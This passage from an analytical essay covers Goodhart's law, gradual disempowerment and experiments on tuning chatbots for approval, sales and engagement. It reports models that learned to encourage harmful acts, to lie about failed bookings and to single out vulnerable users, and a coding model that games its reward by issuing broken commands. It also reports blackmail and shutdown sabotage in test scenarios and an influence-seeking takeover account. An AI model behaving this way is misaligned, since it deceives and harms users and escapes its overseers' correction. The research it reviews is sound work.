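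It is unclear how often deployers face errors like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score answers during training, and found them consistent with light tails. But reward models are not business metrics, and Kwa and colleagues also say that value and error are probably not independent in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence between value and error does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. That can't be true of every kind of dependence, as the next example shows.

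### When the metric rises with the harm

A deployer has 10 units of design effort to split between usefulness, h, and features that make users dependent, d. Engagement is h + 1.5d and user welfare is h − d. Putting all the effort into usefulness gives engagement of 10 and welfare of 10, while putting it all into dependence gives engagement of 15 and welfare of −10. Each unit moved from h to d raises engagement by 0.5 and lowers welfare by 2, so a deployer who cares only about engagement will put all 10 units into dependence.

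Such a deployer doesn't need to understand the formula, because it could try random splits and keep the one with the most engagement. The table compares the average result with the result from the first example.

| Configurations tested | First example: metric | First example: true value | Second example: engagement | Second example: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 14.5 | −8.2 |
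| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 15.0 | −9.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 15.0 | −10.0 |

In the first example, error is random and takes no effort to produce, so the highest scores tend to combine a good configuration with a lucky error. In the second, the deployer produces the error with effort that could have gone into usefulness. More testing then makes users worse off, even though every quantity has a limit and there is no heavy tail. If the weight on dependence were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the same deployer would put all its effort into usefulness. Experiments have to determine whether the measures used for real products give dependence enough weight to draw effort away from usefulness.

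Past data may not reveal the danger of optimising a poor measure. If earlier products differed mostly in how useful they were, engagement would have tracked welfare quite well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar case, in which a recommendation algorithm's user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has already shown. The metric estimated the user's satisfaction but understated this drift. They drew 100,000 values of one setting and kept the value with the best metric. It scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available value would have scored 56,539, even though the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across all the values. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, and it has only one user.

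Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result, in which the metric need not rise with harm and only has to leave something out. They assume that:

- people value several attributes of the world, and more of any one is always better;
- limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes;
- the metric rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest;
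- an AI system pushes the metric as high as it will go.

Resources that support an ignored attribute add nothing to the metric, so the system has a reason to move them. If the process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Under two further conditions, total utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the metric includes. The first is roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

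Utility can become "arbitrarily low" only if something people value can fall arbitrarily far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the metric covers only the first two and no attribute can fall below zero, maximising it puts about 7.1 into each of them and nothing into the others, for a total of 14.1. Users lose almost a third of the possible benefit, which is bad but hardly catastrophic. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) complain that theory in this area typically does not distinguish suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose comparing an outcome with what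 would have happened if nobody had deployed the system.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the bad result. If the system has to leave the attributes that the metric ignores as they are, any gain on a suitable metric is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the metric to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and does not hinder people from making them. Deployers can usually meet the last condition today, but the model also assumes that whoever revises the metric wants users to be better off.

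### How selection by a firm compares with training

Training also favours whatever scores well, and the first worked example describes it closely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that optimising a language model against a learned reward resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. The pattern held both when they picked the best of many answers and when they shifted the model's whole distribution of answers. An earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), found a similar relation between the proxy score and the "gold" score for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning. Both studies used a reward model as the gold standard in place of human judges, so their results are better evidence about how optimisation works than about human welfare.

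A firm usually has far fewer options to choose from than a training run does. Picking one configuration out of 100 takes less than seven bits, whereas training makes a long series of adjustments guided by the score. A firm can also find only behaviour that one of its configurations already produces, while training can make very unlikely behaviour common. But Wahi warns against ranking the dangers by reach alone, because a single line in a prompt can change behaviour a great deal and a fault in the metric may lie close to the starting point.

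Firms are also slower, since a test on live users may take days or weeks, though software that rewrites prompts automatically can reduce the difference. This gives people more time to notice a problem. Staff can also read a prompt and restore the old version, which is much easier than working out what a change to the weights has done.

A firm that selects among versions of a system may add a danger that training lacked. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that could score better either by predicting well or by changing what they had to predict. In simple tests, ordinary training did not lead systems to change what they had to predict. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, learners often did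 adopt that strategy, although the performance metric was the same. In a simulated recommender, the loop made users' interests drift earlier and faster. A company that keeps whichever version performs best over several months might have a similar effect, even if each version was trained only to predict the next click. The comparison isn't exact, because the outer loop copied weights as well as settings, and the drift in users' interests was built into the simulation.

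The largest difference is that nothing in the second example could resist correction, because the deployer does the optimising and h and d are just quantities of effort. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophe becomes likely when a highly capable AI pursues a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex environment. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. They accept that most known reward hacking is benign and that people can typically fix it by changing the objective. A firm that selects a chatbot for engagement has a poor objective but lacks that kind of competence. This would change if the firm gave a very capable agent the engagement target and let the agent work out how to meet it.

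### Whether AI adds anything

Nothing in the two worked examples is specific to AI. Goodhart's law applies to every business, including shops that chase sales figures, and to schools that chase test results. But Manheim and Garrabrant argue that its effects matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful, and that AI increases this power.

The table only partly supports them. If the error is independent and normal, extra optimisation helps users. If the metric clearly rises with harm, a firm that tests ten designs by hand already causes most of the harm, and testing 10,000 lowers welfare only from −8.2 to −10. AI makes the most difference when harmful configurations are rare and score very well. If one configuration in 1,000 is like this, a firm that tests 10 has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a firm that uses AI to generate and test 10,000 will almost certainly find one and keep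 it.

AI may also increase how much a product can help or harm people. In the second example, a deployer with 20 units of effort could produce welfare of 20 or −20. A chatbot that talks to each user every day can probably do more good or harm than the layout of a shop can.

Ordinary businesses have some protection, because customers who feel badly served tend to leave and the loss shows up in the accounts. That protection is weaker when the harm is dependence, because dependent customers stay. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices already make such failures worse. The objection is right that the problem is old, which makes the record of older industries more relevant. But remedies that worked on slower and weaker optimisation may not work as well on AI.

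## The theory of gradual disempowerment

A deployer that optimises a poor metric can usually replace the metric once somebody notices the harm. The theory of gradual disempowerment concerns what might happen when thousands of organisations hand decisions to AI, each for its own reasons. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the concept in 2025, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which criticises it. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without anybody intending it, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

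### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and accept its authority. People can withhold their labour, money or consent, which gives them some influence even over leaders who care little about them.

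AI could remove governments' and firms' need for people. If AI systems do the work and make most economic decisions, a strike no longer stops production. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms loses little when its citizens are poor. People without wages also buy less, so firms have more reason to produce for governments and for each other.

Culture might change for a similar reason. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical commentary, praises the observation that cultures have always had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A society that adopted beliefs harmful to its own members would fall behind its neighbours. Once AI does the work, such beliefs would no longer hold a society back economically.

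The next step in the argument is that competition favours organisations that remove people from their decisions. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and only one keeps people in charge. If the automated firm grows by 10% a year and the other by 7%, the automated firm will be about twice as large after 25 years, and the other will still have a third of their combined business. If the automated firm grows by 30% a year instead, it will be about 130 times as large, and the other will have less than 1% of their combined business. These rates are invented, but they show that a slight advantage for organisations that remove people isn't enough for the argument to hold. The argument also assumes that governments can't or won't impose the same limits on everyone.

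Losses of influence in one area cause losses in the others. People with less money have less political influence, and a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their incomes. AI also gives the state new ways to shape what people believe, which could make it harder for them to organise. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off any revolution. By then people would have lost the means to regain their influence.

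The theory's starting point may be its weakest part. Governments also look after people who will never work again, because of laws, moral beliefs and the votes of their relatives. A defender can answer that these all developed in societies that depended on human labour. Nobody knows how well they would last in a society that didn't.

### Two related accounts

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar decline that starts with proxies. Machine learning makes measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, much easier to pursue than the goals people actually have, such as less crime. An automated police service might reduce reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Christiano expects people to deal with such problems for a while by improving the proxies and banning particular abuses. As the systems become more complex, this work becomes too hard for human reasoning,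 so people hand it to AI, which optimises another proxy. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to the usual fear of a takeover. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that is the best way to gain it. They would stop once society was too dependent on automation to recover from a widespread failure. Christiano presents both halves as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", alignment as he defined it in 2018. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline could happen even if each system does what its designers intend. Their argument therefore has more in common with deployment failures in which the model did as the deployer asked.

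*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent AI causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. The paper's example is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and manipulation and surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents, and the blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and war. A healthier society might have coped, but each earlier disruption had reduced this one's ability to correct itself. Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may work efficiently but no longer for people.

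Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that disruption can spread widely, but not her claim that it could be irreversible, since economies largely recovered.

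*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a precedent with the same limitation. On 6 May 2010 a single large sell order set off selling by automated trading programs, which erased almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. Prices rebounded within half an hour. Chin argues that a gradual change can prepare the way for a sudden failure, since the crash took minutes but traders had spent years automating the market. Nobody lost their life or autonomy in the crash, as Chin acknowledges. Because the market recovered quickly, the crash illustrates fragility better than it illustrates lasting loss of control.

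### What would count as a preview

Chin attributes the hazard to AI with general abilities, which most people want for its benefits. This makes it hard to manage the risk by restricting development, so much of the responsibility for managing it falls to the people who decide how society uses AI. Deployers make many of those decisions. Amazon let a coding tool act on live systems, health systems let a score help choose which patients got extra care, and New York let a chatbot explain its laws. None of these handovers required a model with hostile aims, and neither does gradual disempowerment, which is the main reason to think that failures of deployed AI might be an early sign of it.

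But nearly every use of software hands over some decision, and most are harmless. A failure would have to show four things to count as a preview:

- **Decisions pass to AI.** The system decides something that a person used to decide, or people approve its decisions without really checking them.
- **People prefer it.** Whoever could keep the decision chooses to hand it over, and still does so after learning about the faults.
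- **Competitors have to follow.** Organisations that keep people in charge lose business, investment or influence to those that don't.
- **Correction gets harder.** Taking a decision back costs more or takes longer than it would have done earlier.

All four conditions have to hold in the same field. If organisations don't have to follow competitors that hand control to AI, some will keep people in charge and others can copy them. If correction stays easy, people can hand over a lot of control and still take it back.

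The second condition is about the people who control the decision, who may not be the people it affects. Patients, for example, did not choose the health risk score. Users' preference for a system would also matter, because it could make a deployer reluctant to withdraw the system. Records of everyday use can show whether people are becoming dependent.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička mainly criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out much of how societies behave. He examines Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh in detail and finds feedback that worsens the decline but none that restrains it. People in these accounts mostly watch while their society declines. This criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries, though she expects fragility to increase overall.

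Jedlička thinks one missing piece is that people act on what they expect. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to disempower them might act against it in large enough numbers to prevent that. Jedlička calls a sufficiently large reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it.

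Jedlička also points to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. He adds that the people AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. But he concedes that the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, which makes those revolts poor evidence that resistance succeeds.

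A third objection is that countries will adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its economy. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", in Kulveit and colleagues' words. Christiano would answer that states which slow down fall behind economically and militarily. As with the two firms, how far they fall behind depends on how much growth they lose by holding back. A bloc could still be powerful after 25 years of growing three percentage points more slowly than the others, but not after 25 years of growing 23 points more slowly.

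Some of Jedlička's points support the theory he criticises. He argues that small decisions can send history in different directions because early choices become hard to reverse. His example is a British law of 1846 that settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. But sunk costs and established routines could also stop a hospital from going back to human judgement after it has reorganised its work around an AI system. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on AI and who would defend it against restrictions.

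He says his critique widens the range of possible futures rather than predicting one, and he does not rule out disempowerment. A failed revolt could entrench it. He also warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. His argument therefore counts more against a smooth decline than against eventual disempowerment.

Public anger after a failure is a sign that the kind of feedback missing in gradual disempowerment is present. By this reasoning, a system that embarrasses its deployer is less worrying than one whose faults go unnoticed or please its users.

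### Whether AI would warn its owners

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects instead that if developers solve alignment, the leaders of governments and AI companies will have truthful assistants that are far better than any human adviser. These assistants would warn the leaders if they were on course to lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would need to agree to change direction. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so each side could punish the other for breaking an agreement, which would make it easier to sustain.

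The commentary also questions the economic step. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital, even when nobody earns a wage. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. On this account, the likely result is a very unequal society in which a small group has most of the power. An informal estimate in the commentary, from notes labelled "very rough", is that the disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

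The objection is strong against the claim that *all* people would lose power, but it offers much less reassurance to everyone outside the small group. According to the commentary, the theory is far more convincing as an account of how most people might lose influence while owners and officials keep theirs. An assistant loyal to a company's owners, for example, would not necessarily warn the company's customers.

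Even powerful people might not want the warning. The commentary makes the best case for this by describing a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms selling products built on their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so sellers spend less on truthfulness. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and those who object use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen, because firms only have to sell what their customers want. The scenario does assume that the AI systems are somewhat misaligned, so developers have not fully solved alignment in it.

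New York was slow to withdraw its chatbot, which is slight evidence that warnings can be ignored. But the bot's errors mainly threatened business owners and their employees, not the officials who could have removed it. People who learn they are losing their own power have a much stronger reason to act. A better test would be whether an organisation that discovered it could no longer run an important process without AI rebuilt its ability to do so or carried on regardless.

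### Whether courts, markets and voters reverse bad handovers

A gradual problem gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work on disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help. If everyone is losing power, everyone has a reason to stop it. Existing institutions already reverse some bad handovers to AI. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake, and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage.

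Kulveit and colleagues reply that gradual disempowerment would weaken these same institutions. Customers can punish a company as long as they have money to spend elsewhere, and voters can remove a government as long as it depends on their cooperation. Christiano likewise expects correction to work at first. Successful corrections today are therefore about equally likely whether or not the theory is true, so they are only weak evidence against it.

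If the theory predicts that correction will work for now, it did not predict the city's slowness to correct its chatbot. Its supporters therefore can't count that slowness as confirmation while dismissing Amazon's quick response as too early to matter. The theory differs from its rivals in predicting that correction becomes harder as organisations hand more over to AI, which audits and case histories could test.

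Christiano also argues that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and it might take a medium-sized failure to persuade them to pay for stronger protection. Their success in fixing small failures could then leave them less prepared for a large one, although it would also have prevented a lot of harm.

### What an isolated failure can establish

A single incident can meet the first condition and give some evidence on the second. It can't show what happens to competitors, or whether correction is getting harder, because both require comparisons.

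| Condition | What one failure can show | What needs evidence over time |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions pass to AI | That a system made a decision a person used to make, and nobody checked it | Whether people are handing over more decisions, and more important ones |
| People prefer it | That a deployer kept the system after learning about its faults | Whether the deployer would still choose it if a good alternative were available |
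| Competitors have to follow | At most, that a manager felt pressure from rivals | Whether organisations that keep people in charge do worse than similar ones that don't |
| Correction gets harder | How long one repair took, and whether staff could do the work without the system | Whether similar faults take longer to repair as reliance on AI grows |

The Kiro outage partly meets the first condition, since the tool acted on a live system without the peer review that Amazon later required. It doesn't support the fourth, because Amazon was able to change its rules soon afterwards. The health risk score influenced a decision about care, and other designers also predict cost, but that doesn't prove competition forced any of them to do so. New York's chatbot is a poor test of the third condition, because the city has no direct rival in explaining its own rules to local businesses.

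Trends in repair times can also mislead. Suppose an organisation has ten faults, of which eight take one week each to repair and two take 20 weeks each. The average is 4.8 weeks. If better tools then prevent all the easy faults, the average rises to 20 weeks, even though no repair has become harder. To test the fourth condition, researchers would need to compare faults of similar difficulty and seriousness, and check whether the organisation still has people who could do the work themselves.

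## Experiments on optimising for approval, sales and engagement

Repair records can show how well an organisation handles a fault, but not whether its business targets caused the fault. The formal models don't settle this either, because the damage they predict depends on how far harmful behaviour raises the metric. Researchers can test for a causal link more directly by tuning an AI model for something a business would reward and comparing it with the original.

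### Training on users' approval

Companies have a reason to train chatbots on users' ratings, because these are free and paid raters are expensive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations, and the researchers adjusted its weights towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from replies that earned a thumbs-down. The updated model was then used in the next round.

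Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
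- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the dangers.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme their views.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy chats so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation included background on the user that suggested whether they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still singled out the vulnerable users when the background did not mention gullibility.

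Harm to so few users is hard to find. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, did not reveal the harm either. The model scored about the same on them as it had before training.

The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what training on bad ratings does but doesn't measure how common such ratings are. They concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful option then had a good experience. They argue that a small minority of real users who responded this way would be enough to cause the problem. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found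 in the same year that training for raters' approval can lead a model to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

The models are old and small by today's standards. Williams and colleagues got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but this doesn't show how a much more capable model would respond. They also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, which might have favoured slower and subtler manipulation. Harm was not much greater than with one or two steps, which they blame on unstable training.

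Some developers are interested in using real ratings in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how to train a chatbot on the heart reactions users give its replies. The method uses hearts partly because they correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users stay.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained each model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what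 the audience thought of both versions.

The table gives results for the second method. The audience compared the trained model's texts with the original model's, and "Gain" is how far the trained model's win rate was above 50%. The other columns show how often GPT-4o, a larger model, found harmful content in the original model's texts and in the trained model's.

| Target | Model | Gain (percentage points) | False or misleading claims | Other harmful content |
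|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | Not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | Not measured |
| Votes | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Votes | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Attention | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Attention | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% → 1.4% |

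Harmful content increased in most cases, but usually from a low level and not by much. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, although its posts became more popular. Some of the paper's headline comparisons also combine results from different models. For example, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

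The sales results are weak evidence that customers' choices caused the deception. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its pitches became barely more popular. If it wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of false pitches rose from about 9 to 14, which could easily be due to chance or a side effect of any further training. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to distinguish these explanations from the effect of competition.

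Llama's pitches became more popular, but only 2.6% of them contained a false claim. Even if all of those won because of the false claim, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. A company could therefore probably have banned false claims and kept most of the benefit. But El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so enforcing such a ban would take more than an instruction.

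People preferred Llama's pitches from after training about as often as the simulated customers did, so relying on simulation is a smaller problem here than it might seem. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches from before and after training, people chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. This check covered one model and one task, nobody spent any money, and the result doesn't show that people were responding to the false claims.

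### How people respond to flattery

Tests with real people can show whether a company would gain from a harmful feature. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery was by giving 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

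They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply to it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat with an AI. In each experiment, some participants got responses that endorsed their behaviour, and the others got responses that disapproved of it.

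Participants who got the endorsement were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the live chats. They also felt surer that they were right. Yet they rated the flattering responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to reconcile.

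Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that the flattering AI in the live chats was OpenAI's GPT-4o with added instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". No model was trained for the chats. The researchers decided how the AI would behave, and any deployer could do the same without changing the weights. The experiments therefore measure the reward for flattery but don't show what a model would learn from it.

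The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral AI for comparison, so part of the difference between the groups could come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also mostly measured stated intentions, although participants in the imagined conflicts wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

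*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, and the effects of flattery were smaller. In the longest study, 1,364 people were divided between a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Over that period, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, and people with the flattering AI were no less intellectually humble.

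A separate test with 1,099 people compared a single conversation with the flattering AI to one with the neutral AI. The flattering AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at seeing the other side. The test did not measure willingness to repair the relationship, as the original experiments did, so it isn't a failed replication. But it suggests that part of the original effect may have come from the disapproving AI.

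The preference for flattery held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three versions, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Both 2026 papers share authors with the original, so they are not independent checks on it.

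### Whether an incentive becomes a disposition

Training a model on a business target makes it harder to separate faults in the model's setting from faults in the model itself. If a company rewards its model for sales and the model learns to make false claims, deleting an instruction may not stop them, because the tendency is now in the weights. The company's poor choice of target is a governance problem that has also created an alignment problem.

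Both training experiments support this claim in a limited sense. El and Zou tested their models on products not used in training, so the extra false claims did not depend on a customer rewarding them at that moment. The models also had instructions to be truthful. By Christiano's definition, a model that keeps misleading customers when its deployer really wants honesty may not be trying to do what the deployer wants.

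A stronger version of the claim is that the reward gives a model a general aim, such as winning approval by any means. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour spread to related situations and often to quite different ones. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which deception learned from human feedback sometimes spread to unrelated subjects. But scores on the sycophancy tests barely changed, which suggests that much of what the models learned was narrower than a general aim.

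When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They compare this to people finding reasons for what they already want to do. They also warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically significant change in deception after 50 steps of training on a reward that favoured the business over honesty. The rate of deception rose by only two percentage points. This short run shows that a business reward need not change a model's honesty quickly, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from longer training.

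The flattery experiments show why a company might train a flattering model, but they are not evidence that any company has done so. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training for immediate satisfaction has already made models more flattering, and OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 makes this more plausible. However, Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on ratings and how much comes from the text models were first trained on.

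Cursor's coding model, Composer, shows how a business reward can shape a model's habits. Cursor, the company whose coding tool deleted PocketOS's data, trains Composer on how users respond to it. According to daily.dev, a site for software developers, Cursor releases a newly trained version every five hours. Cursor's system originally discarded examples in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer therefore learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions.

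Here a company used feedback from real users to update Composer's weights. This led to reward hacking, though it did far less harm than the behaviour in the simulations. The training also did some good. Users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, according to daily.dev.

### Whether removing the reward removes the behaviour

The flattery experiments show that deleting a bad instruction may not be quite enough to stop an AI from flattering users. To make their neutral AI, Ibrahim and colleagues ran GPT-4o without any instruction to take the user's side, then added a second step to remove any remaining flattery, because language models tend to flatter anyway. A deployer that deletes its own bad instruction still has whatever tendencies the developer's training left behind. This somewhat weakens the argument that these failures are a product problem,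 which a company can fix just by changing what it rewards or deleting an instruction.

If training has changed the weights, ending the reward does not change them back. The company can return to an earlier version, if it kept one and is willing to lose later improvements, or it can train against the behaviour. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found that training on a reward for honesty reduced how often the model lied. This offers some support for further training, but does not show that it would undo habits from a long period of training for sales.

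Williams and colleagues tested keeping the reward but adding safeguards, a compromise that a company might prefer. They mixed in safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but the therapy chatbot stayed nearly as harmful. Its scores on standard tests still improved, which could mislead a company that relied on them. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. The chatbot need not have intended to evade the filter, because steering users away was the best-scoring behaviour left once the filter had removed the lies.

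Cursor's experience is more encouraging. The company began counting broken tool commands as failures and says this fixed the problem. That is its own account of its product, but it is plausible because the new rule removed the advantage of issuing a broken command. Cursor could also see the fault and had a strong reason to fix it, since a coding tool that leaves work undone annoys paying customers.

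Companies have less reason to act against flattery, because users like it. A regulator could try to change this by requiring a warning. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a conflict with the flattering AI. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Labels that warned of flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. People who saw these warnings were slightly less willing to return to the chatbot (by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations), so a company that had to display one would lose a little of what it gains from flattery.

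## Experiments that vary the model or its setting

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, a poor business target can lead to a fault in the model's weights. It is often harder to tell whether an AI agent's failure comes from the model or its setting. Researchers can investigate by changing one and keeping the other the same.

### Changing the instructions

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional scenarios that threatened the models' goals or continued existence, and some of them resorted to blackmail. The researchers said the consistency across developers suggests a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's approach (Fortune, 2025). But they also said they had deliberately left the models few options and forced them into "binary choices between failure and harm". Because the models shared this constraint, their similar behaviour could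 come from the scenario as easily as from something the models have in common.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) found that apparent self-preservation depended heavily on wording. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind built a similar test for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The model fetched problems one at a time by running a command. The third problem came with a warning that running the command again would shut down the machine. If the model went ahead, it could not hand in its answers.

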